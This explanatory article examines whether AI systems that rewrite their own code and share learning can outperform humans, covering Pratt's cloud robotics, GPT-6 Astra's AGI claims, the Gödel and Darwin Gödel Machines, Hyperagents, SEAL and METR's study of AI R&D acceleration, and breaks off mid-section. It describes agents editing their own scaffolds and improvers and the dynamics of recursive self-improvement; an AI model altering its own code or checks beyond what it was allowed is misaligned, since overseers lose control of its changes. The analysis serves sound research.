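# Can AI systems that rewrite their own code and share what they learn outperform humans at most cognitive tasks?

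## The claim and the argument behind it

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and nearly all the AI systems that have made news in the past decade use it. One claim is that deep learning, combined with machines that can change their own code and share what they learn with other machines through the cloud, produces systems that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. The parts of this claim date back about ten years and come from different people who had different machines in mind, and some parts have held up better than others.

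### Networks, weights and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label, while a language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

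Nobody writes the weights by hand. They begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The network produces an output for some example, a program measures the error $L$, and calculus gives, for every weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would reduce that error. The program then nudges each weight that way,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and moves on to the next batch of examples. After enough repetitions the network does something useful, often without its makers being able to say how. "AI is grown, more than designed" is how Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, puts it in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

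Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, so using a chatbot does not change them. Anything the model picks up during a conversation exists only in the text of that conversation and is lost with it unless another program saves it. A system that improves itself therefore needs a way to change its weights or to save what it learns outside them. Because the weights are a file, copying them copies everything the network has learned, and people have no equivalent way to pass on a skill.

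Large language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by humans. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a machine can check the result quickly, such as writing a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. It works less well on judgment-heavy tasks such as choosing a research direction, where a score may take years to arrive and experts may dispute it.

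A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Engineers therefore run it inside a scaffold (also called a "harness"), an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold might send the model's output to a web browser, feed the result back in, and repeat. A model with a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal is an agent. OpenAI says its newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, can work as an agent to analyze scientific data, plot the results, build a website and test the site's features. A scaffold is readable code, so an agent that can edit programs can, at least in principle, edit its own scaffold.

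### From cloud robotics to code-writing machines

The sharing part of the claim comes from robotics. Gill Pratt oversaw the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research contest in which robots had to turn valves, climb stairs and drive a car. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) compared the state of robotics to the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified very quickly, perhaps because animals had evolved vision. Computing, data storage and communications had been improving exponentially for years, and two newer technologies, deep learning and "cloud robotics", could now exploit them. Cloud robotics is James Kuffner's term for an arrangement in which every robot learns from the experiences of all robots. Pratt expected the two technologies to reinforce each other in a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth".

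Pratt's proposed mechanism was memory. Engineers had traditionally broken a robot's job into pieces and hand-coded an algorithm for each. With cheap storage and fast networks, a robot could instead search a huge stock of past experiences for one that matched its situation. He estimated that people communicate at about 10 bits per second and machines at more than a billion, roughly 100 million times faster. A robot could also start adding to common knowledge almost as soon as it was switched on, whereas humans need decades of learning first.

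Pratt also considered the objection that robots might, like chess programs, get better at well-defined jobs while leaving most real problems unsolved. Chess programs had beaten the best human players, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had pointed out that none of them could handle even tic-tac-toe. In a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, Pratt replied that chess programs had the rules of chess built in, whereas deep learning used general techniques with little domain-specific structure. It had already moved from speech recognition to vision, at a speed that surprised even experts.

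He predicted less on this basis than his title suggests. He thought it reasonable to assume that robots would, in the not-too-distant future, match humans at any "associative memory problem", which means recognizing that a new input resembles something stored. Such problems cover much less than most cognitive tasks, and he predicted that robots would match people, whereas the later claim is that machines will outperform them. Before the explosion could come, researchers had to solve what he called the "generalizable knowledge representation problem", or how to store what a robot learns in a form that applies elsewhere. He gave no date because "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict", a line that Hsu quotes in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*. His argument depends on two technologies, and neither is machines that rewrite their own code.

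Ashutosh Saxena, who had worked on letting one robot reuse what a differently built robot had learned about lifting cups, was bolder about timing. He told MIT Technology Review in 2016 to expect "an explosion in the ability of robots" within five to ten years. That period is now ending, and robots have not kept up with chatbots. Language models could learn from the text of the internet, but no comparable store of physical interactions exists for robots, Fortune (2026) reported in January. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortfall a "100,000-year data gap", according to The Robot Report. In the Toyota Research Institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, Pratt, who now heads the institute, warns that limited data, hype and the difficulty of real reasoning still stand in the way of useful deployment at scale.

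This difficulty is somewhat circular. Cloud robotics was supposed to supply the data, but robots only gather much experience once many of them are at work, and few customers want a fleet of robots that cannot yet do the job. The idea survives, still mostly as a plan, in the "data flywheel" that Fortune reports from the robotics company Skild. Its founder expects the first firm to deploy robots widely to win.

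The part of the claim about machines writing code reached the general press two years after Pratt's article. The Next Web's *Google's AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) reported on AutoML, a Google system that automatically searched for good designs for other machine-learning systems. It said that one AutoML design reached 82 percent accuracy on an image-recognition task, and that another scored 42 percent at marking several points within an image, against 39 percent for human-designed software. The article predicted machines that would "self-update" and write custom programs for unforeseen problems, but said that the singularity was not close. It did not discuss machines sharing what they learn with one another.

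Even taken at face value, this evidence supported less than the headline claimed. In the second test, a machine's design beat a human's design by three percentage points on one task. That result compares designers of image software. It doesn't show how the software compares with a person looking at the same picture. AutoML was also designing other systems rather than rewriting itself.

The claim combines ideas from three sources. Deep learning and sharing come from Pratt, code-writing machines come from 2017 press coverage, and the phrase about outperforming humans at most tasks comes from a separate debate about general intelligence. Pratt's argument does not need the combined forecast, and his caveats count against it, though the mention of the cloud may lead readers to credit him with all of it.

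### The claim in September 2026

That separate debate concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which an early definition quoted by Fortune (2025) describes as the ability to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived, saying, "I think it might be about this model". He closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026).

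Brockman's other remarks that day were softer. He left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim that Astra is AGI, as Business Standard notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's charter sets a firmer standard, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Brockman did not try to show that Astra meets it.

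The people around him were no clearer about what the term means. Days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a repost of a Guardian report. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also calls Astra AGI, but Tom's Hardware notes that he had already announced in March that AGI had arrived. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, reasonably argues that people should agree on what counts as AGI before anyone announces having reached it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old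 can do and Astra cannot.

The most striking number in the launch came from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Its current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, which differ mainly because of the scaffold. Under the standard scaffold, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The second scaffold preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Extra reasoning effort does not explain the gap, since with the effort setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent under the second scaffold and 35.2 percent under the first.

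ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the richer scaffold needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is a real comparison with people on tasks that reward learning something new, and ARC Prize had expected humans to keep their lead. The foundation nonetheless states, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It repeats the reason it gave at the benchmark's launch for why a perfect score would not prove AGI: the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, which is much more than one family of games could show.

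### Four premises

Put together, these strands make an argument with four premises:

1. Systems can usefully change themselves, by altering the code or weights that produce their own behaviour or their successors'.
2. What one system learns can reach all the others.
3. These two powers produce fast gains, and the gains carry over to cognitive work in general.
4. The level reached exceeds that of humans on most cognitive tasks.

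Pratt argued for the second premise and, with conditions, for fast growth in robots' abilities. The Next Web's article was about the first premise. Brockman's remarks come closest to the fourth premise and don't depend on the first two.

The fourth premise could be true even if the first two played no part. Suppose engineers train one very large network on text and verifiable tasks, freeze its weights, and run it on a single computer with no connection to any other. If it beats people at most cognitive tasks, the fourth premise holds, even though the system has neither changed its own code nor learned anything from another machine. Astra is not quite such a case, but it shows the problem. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialized chips in its largest training run so far, and that, for the first time, other models had a significant role in supervising the training. That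 supervision is a modest form of the first premise, but the number of chips is a rival explanation for the same scores, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

Machines can also share what they learn or improve their own tools without becoming generally more able. In 2016, Google's researchers had several robots pool their experience into a common model of a skill, so that each could learn from the others, but Google Research's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* describes the skills as still relatively simple. Astra wrote its own tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test. In one maze game, it started with a route-finder and added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Whether that counts as a system changing itself depends on the definition, but the tools were specific to the game and would not help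 with an unrelated task such as preparing a tax return.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which can fail in two ways. The gains may come slowly, because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because testing it takes time. They may also come quickly but only on tasks where a machine can check the answer, which is a modern version of Brooks's point about chess. The word "yields" in the original claim implies causation, which a high score cannot establish. Establishing it requires comparing the same system with and without the ability to change itself, or with and without what other machines have learned, on tasks it has not practised.

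## What counts as a system programming itself

Researchers must decide which changes count as self-programming before they can compare a system with and without that ability. In the first premise, self-programming means that a system changes the code or weights behind its own behavior or its successor's. This is narrower than change in general, since every neural network changes during training and most programs store data as they run.

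An agent can change in two places, its weights and its scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by which of the two an update changes. Scaffold changes are usually quicker to make and easier to undo, while weight changes take longer but can improve performance on many tasks.

The same survey applies a stricter test to older systems. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved with practice, but its learning procedure stayed as Samuel wrote it, so Ren and colleagues class it as a learning system and not a fully self-improving one. Few of today's systems would fully pass that test. Each can change only part of the machinery that improves it, so it is useful to ask how much each can change.

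### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can reach all of it. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's short history of the field, *2006* (2007), lists the parts. The machine's software contains axioms that describe its hardware, the software itself and whatever its designers know about the environment. It also contains a utility function, a formula for how well things are going, such as the total reward the machine can expect. A proof searcher then works through pairs, each made of a candidate proof and a candidate program, until it finds a proof that running the program would raise utility. Roughly, the machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that

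$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep the current program and go on searching}].$$

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber therefore argues in *Goedel Machines* that every rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorems place on what can be proved. The proof searcher is also part of the software, and the machine may delete it if it can prove that doing so would be better.

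Nobody has built a practical system that proves a change to its own code will help before making it. Suppose an engineer wants to give a coding agent a new tool for running tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse an agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that predict what a large network will do with it and axioms about the software projects the agent will meet, and no one has either. Even with good axioms, the search for a proof could take too long. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as potentially intractable.

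*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a self-rewriting program and its proof searcher as data that a single fixed program could simulate, given the same resources. Self-rewriting therefore doesn't let a machine solve problems that no fixed program could solve. It may help a machine find good programs sooner, but experiments have to show this.

### From AutoML to a coding agent that edits itself

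According to The Next Web, Google's AutoML program searched for better neural network designs by running thousands of simulations to find the parts worth improving, changing them, and repeating the process until it reached its goal. The networks it designed took no part in designing the next ones, although the article called the system "self-replicating". The search program stayed as Google's engineers had written it, so a second run would have started no better at searching than the first.

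In the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, a coding agent modifies its own code. Where Schmidhuber required a proof, the DGM tests each changed agent on a benchmark and builds on the agents that do well. Zhang and colleagues began with one deliberately simple agent. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen weights. The scaffold gave the model one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only display or overwrite a whole file. The scaffold is itself a folder of Python code, so improving the agent is a programming task that the agent can attempt.

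Each round starts with the choice of a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the original agent. An agent $i$ with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ (between 0 and 1) and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The first factor favors agents that score well and the second favors agents that the search has neglected. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. The same agent with four children gets 0.1. An agent that solves 20 percent of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.05, so it will seldom become a parent, but it still can.

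A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task. That could have let answers leak into the child, but Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of it.

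Testing happens in stages because it is expensive. Every child attempts ten tasks, and those that show they can still edit code attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of children met this standard. The best agent from that run had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both ancestors.

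After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These gains came from sensible, ordinary changes. The DGM gave its agents an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single string, and had them make several attempts at a problem, with another model choosing the best.

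### What the control runs show

Trying 80 variations on a crude agent should produce a better one, so a rise from 20 to 50 percent doesn't by itself show that self-modification worked. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran versions of the DGM with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
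| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the third row, the agents still improve, but the improved agents don't write the later changes. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Most of the gain thus came from search and testing, while letting better agents write the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Removing the archive reduced the gains more than removing self-modification did, because one poor change then handicapped every later agent.

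Even the 11 points may be an overestimate, because the versions ran for the same number of rounds but on different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while a run without self-modification, or without the archive, cost about $10,000. Nobody knows how the cheaper versions would have scored with another $12,000. Chance is a less serious worry, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

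The gains carried over to other models much better on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues switched the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent, against 19.0 percent for the original scaffold with the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality too, but gains of little more than a point are weak support. The Polyglot run had used o3-mini to attempt the tasks, so its changes may mostly have worked around that model's particular weaknesses.

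The gains also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2 percent, while the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20.0 percent.

The DGM could not change its model's weights, the rules for choosing parents and admitting children, the benchmark used to score the children, or the instructions o1 was given for finding improvements. Those instructions concern coding agents, and the design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself.

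### Choosing parents by their descendants

That assumption is doubtful even within programming. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys systems related to the DGM. One of them, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), also edits its own Python code and uses its best-scoring version to make the next change. New related systems were still appearing in August 2026, including *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Schmidhuber co-authored, changes how the search decides which agent to build on.

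Wang and colleagues noticed that a high-scoring agent can have disappointing descendants while a mediocre one founds a successful line. So they judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their estimate of an agent's promise is the share of all tests passed across its clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests passed} + \text{tests failed in the clade of } a}.$$

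Suppose agent A passes five out of ten tests and its two children pass two each, while agent B passes four and its two children pass seven each. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 9 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18, so HGM would favor building on B.

To check this idea, Wang and colleagues compared each system's guide with the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM's guide and 0.778 for HGM's. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the gap narrows to 0.406 for the DGM and 0.512 for HGM.

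The paper also proves that a system that knew the true value of this quantity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, that tests can be repeated at will, and that only the final agent matters. HGM has only estimates, so the theorem explains why it uses this quantity as a guide but does not guarantee that any particular change will help.

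In a direct comparison, all three systems started from an agent that solved 40 percent of the 60 tasks. HGM's best agent solved 34 tasks (56.7 percent), the DGM's solved 32 (53.3 percent) and SICA's solved 30 (50.0 percent). A couple of lucky results could reorder them, and SICA had also run into repeated errors less than halfway through. The difference in processor time is better evidence for HGM, which used 517 allocated hours while the DGM used 1,231, partly because HGM can stop testing an unpromising agent early.

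### Editing the improver

Programming suits these systems because fixing their own code takes much the same skill as fixing someone else's. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses poetry to illustrate why the DGM might not work in other domains, since an agent that got better at writing poems would not thereby get better at rewriting its scaffold. The paper's solution is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. This system can therefore rewrite its instructions for finding improvements, which the DGM cannot do.

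The new system, DGM-H, did about as well as the DGM at programming, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on Polyglot. The experiments in other fields were more informative. In one, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In another, it wrote reward functions, the scoring formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing human-made solution. On an unseen robot task, the median rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for the existing human-made solution.

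Random guessing would get about half of the accept-or-reject decisions right, but the original agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the early improvement came from fixing the format. The gain of eight percentage points over the human-made reviewer is a better guide to what the system achieved.

The controls again separate the effect of search from that of self-modification. With the meta agent fixed, the median score was 0.0 on papers and 0.213 on the robot task, well below the full system. The unmodified DGM scored 0.0 on both, but when people rewrote its instructions by hand for the new fields, it reached 0.590 and 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from DGM-H. Letting the system edit its own improver roughly replaced the work of an engineer adapting it by hand. That is useful, but it is not evidence of accelerating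 growth.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new field. They took meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve an agent for grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader's score rose from zero to 0.630 within 50 rounds, whereas it stayed at 0.0 with the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent, without its old task agent, worked almost as well (0.620), so the skill was in the meta agent. While developing on the earlier tasks, it had written code to track performance and store lessons from one round to the next.

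This is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving things in general, though the advantage seems to be mostly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task set, the scoring, the method of choosing parents and the model's weights all stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

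*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its scaffold while it works on an actual problem, whereas the DGM spends weeks developing an agent before anyone uses it. The agent starts with only command-line access. The paper reports that it outperformed the best manually designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. A tool written this way only has to help with the current problem, which presumably makes useful changes easier to find, but also gives less reason to expect them to help with the next one.

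### Compared with ordinary agents of the same date

People were also improving coding agents by hand during this period, so those agents are the natural comparison. On SWE-bench, the DGM's best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but closed-source commercial agents did better. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent beat Aider, a popular coding assistant that its developer had tuned for over a year.

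In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the model, HGM raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, higher than any human-designed agent on the leaderboard that used the same model. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set, after removing the tasks that the two sets share. It solved 40.1 percent, against 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, with the same model. About 207 tasks remained, so the difference is one task. The agent's ancestor had solved 34.8 percent, and that five-point gain is better evidence of what the search accomplished.

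"Human-level" in the paper's title refers to this comparison between scaffolds and means that an automatic search designed an agent about as good as those human engineers had designed. The paper has no human baseline on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent programs as well as a human programmer.

Another problem with benchmarks that have long been public is that the tasks or their solutions may have entered a model's training data. Wang and colleagues cite this concern about SWE-bench and also tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live Lite, which has more recent tasks. It solved 27.0 percent of them, still ahead of the previous leader's 24.7 percent, though the low score suggests that these tasks were much harder.

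Switching to a newer model can also produce much of the gain of a long self-improvement run. The DGM's original agent solved 20 percent of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues ran the same starting design with GPT-5 mini, and it solved 40 percent of their 60 tasks before any self-modification. The task samples may not match exactly, but that 20-point difference is two-thirds of the DGM's 30-point gain, and it came from other people's work on the model. None of the systems described so far can do that kind of work on itself, because none can change its model's weights.

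### Changing the weights

A model can take part in its own training by writing the material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage with new information and writes a "self-edit", text for its own further training. An ordinary training procedure then uses that text to update the model's weights. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

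SEAL has more control over its learning than earlier systems that trained on their own output. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its weights changed with every batch of games, but, as *Hyperagents* notes, its learning algorithm was fixed and designed by humans. SEAL's model chooses the form of its training data, although people still wrote the procedure that uses the data to update its weights.

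The trouble comes with the second lesson, and the third. When SEAL absorbed a series of passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it follows from the way training works. The same weights serve many purposes at once. A small training step that reduces the error on new material, $L_{\text{new}}$, changes the error on old material by approximately

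$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}},$$

where each gradient $\nabla L$ collects the slopes of one error with respect to all the weights, and $\eta$ is again the step size. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the new lesson helps with the old material as well. If they point in opposing directions, the old error rises, and nothing in the new training text will reveal it.

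Training on old and new material together would reduce the problem, but it requires keeping the old material and spending compute to train on it again. *STABLE* (2025) instead proposes a gate that checks how much each edit suggested by SEAL would damage existing knowledge, then accepts the edit, scales it down or rejects it. SEAL's edits accumulate in a single set of weights, whereas the DGM needs no such gate because every child is a separate copy and the parent remains in the archive.

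### Why deployed models stay frozen

Most deployed models do not update their weights during use, partly because of forgetting and partly because everyday use rarely provides a reliable measure of whether an answer was good. Code can sometimes be checked with tests, but a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Training on such signals would reinforce mistakes along with good answers, and a malicious user could deliberately teach the model bad behavior.

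Sharing makes this worse. Thousands of people may use the same set of weights, so a change prompted by one of them would affect all the others, and something private from one conversation might turn up in another. Giving each user a separate set of small weight adjustments would keep one user's changes from reaching the others, and methods for training only a small part of a network make this practical. But every user would then have a slightly different model. A developer tests a particular set of weights before release, and those tests become less informative as the model keeps changing.

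Scaffolds avoid most of these problems. An engineer can read a changed line of code or delete a bad note, whereas an unwanted change spread over billions of weights is hard to find and remove. So products usually store memories as text outside the model, and developers train and test new weights before releasing them as a new version.

### Improving the successor

A developer can keep released models frozen and still use them to improve the next generation. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in a 2025 technical report. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. Zhang and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among systems that, like the DGM, use a language model to generate variations on existing code.

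Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the code that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini models. It reported that this code ran 23 percent faster and that total training time fell by 1 percent. The two figures are consistent if the code took up about a twentieth of the training time. This counts as self-programming in the wider sense, since a Gemini model improved the code used to train later Gemini models. But the change made those later models slightly faster to train and did not obviously make them more capable. People also chose which code to improve and decided to use the result.

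The DGM's designers had also imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts and produce new weights, but they left this out because training a large model takes so much computing power. A scaffold can go through 80 versions in two weeks for $22,000, and no one can train 80 frontier models on that budget. The effect of AI assistance on the overall pace of research depends on more than these costs.

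### Borderline cases

A system that needs a person to approve every change still programs itself if the reviewer only blocks changes that look dangerous, because the system finds and tests its own improvements. If the reviewer decides which changes are improvements, a good part of the credit belongs to the reviewer. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and weeded out bad rules. The DGM's controls show how much this kind of selection matters, since the system gained 30 points on SWE-bench with an archive to choose from and three without one.

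Some systems program themselves and also write code for a different model. Only the first activity counts as self-programming. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent wrote and revised an optimizer, a program that uses a small neural network to steer a numerical search. A second agent edited the prompt files containing both agents' instructions. Revising the optimizer is like AutoML's work on image networks, because the optimizer plays no part in designing its next version. The prompt files do shape the next round, so editing them is self-programming. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting optimizers beat human-made ones on three families of problems, but those scores measure the combined effect of both activities.

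*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes Dream-RSI, which replays past discoveries in simulation to improve its policy for exploring but leaves the coding agent unchanged. The DGM does nearly the opposite, changing the coding agent but keeping its method of exploring. Both count as systems programming themselves because the part that changes helps to make the next discovery.

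It is harder to say whether an agent that only edits its notes is programming itself. Ren and colleagues treat memory as part of the scaffold, so they count better notes as a form of self-improvement. That is reasonable for a survey but too broad here, because a chatbot that saves a user's food allergies would then be programming itself. *Hyperagents* contains a clearer distinction. Its agents wrote new code for a memory that lasts from one round to the next, which changed the program. The entries they then added, such as a remark that generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, were new data for the program to read.

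The line between data and code is less clear for language models, because they follow written instructions much as a computer follows code. A note that gives a customer's address is data, but a note that tells the agent to run all the tests before submitting any work will change what it does on every later job. An agent that writes such a rule for itself has done a small amount of programming in English.

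## Whether self-programming speeds up progress

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems showed that an agent can improve its own scaffold, but much of the gain came from search, and none of these systems changed the underlying model. For the third premise to hold, AI's work on AI must also produce gains quickly and keep producing them. The best place to look for evidence of this is inside the companies that train the largest models, where agents can work on the training code, data and experiments behind the next model. People still direct that work, so it is self-programming only in the broader sense that a system helps change its successor.

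### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement. A better model helps researchers find the next advance sooner, and that advance produces a better model still. Working against this is the fact that researchers tend to find the easy advances first, so each later one takes more work. The loop speeds up only if each advance raises productivity by a larger factor than it raises the work needed for the next. If every advance multiplies productivity by $p$ and the work needed for the next one by $h$, the $n$th advance takes

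$$T_n = T_1 \left(\frac{h}{p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In each row, the first advance takes 12 months and every advance makes research 1.5 times as productive.

| Work needed for each new advance | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the previous one | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 times the previous one | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
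| 1.8 times the previous one | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

In the top row, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many advances would fit into five years. This suggests the formula leaves something out, since training runs and experiments take time no matter how clever the researcher is. In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI helps a great deal. Without its help, the fourth advance would take 70 months instead of about 21.

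A company can therefore benefit enormously from AI without runaway growth. A single jump in the pace of research can also look like a loop at first. If one new coding tool doubles that pace and later tools add nothing, progress stays at the faster rate or slows as the problems get harder. Evidence for a loop would have to show the pace rising repeatedly, for reasons other than a larger budget or more staff.

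### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) to find out whether the company's research was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), headcount and AI usage.

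The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

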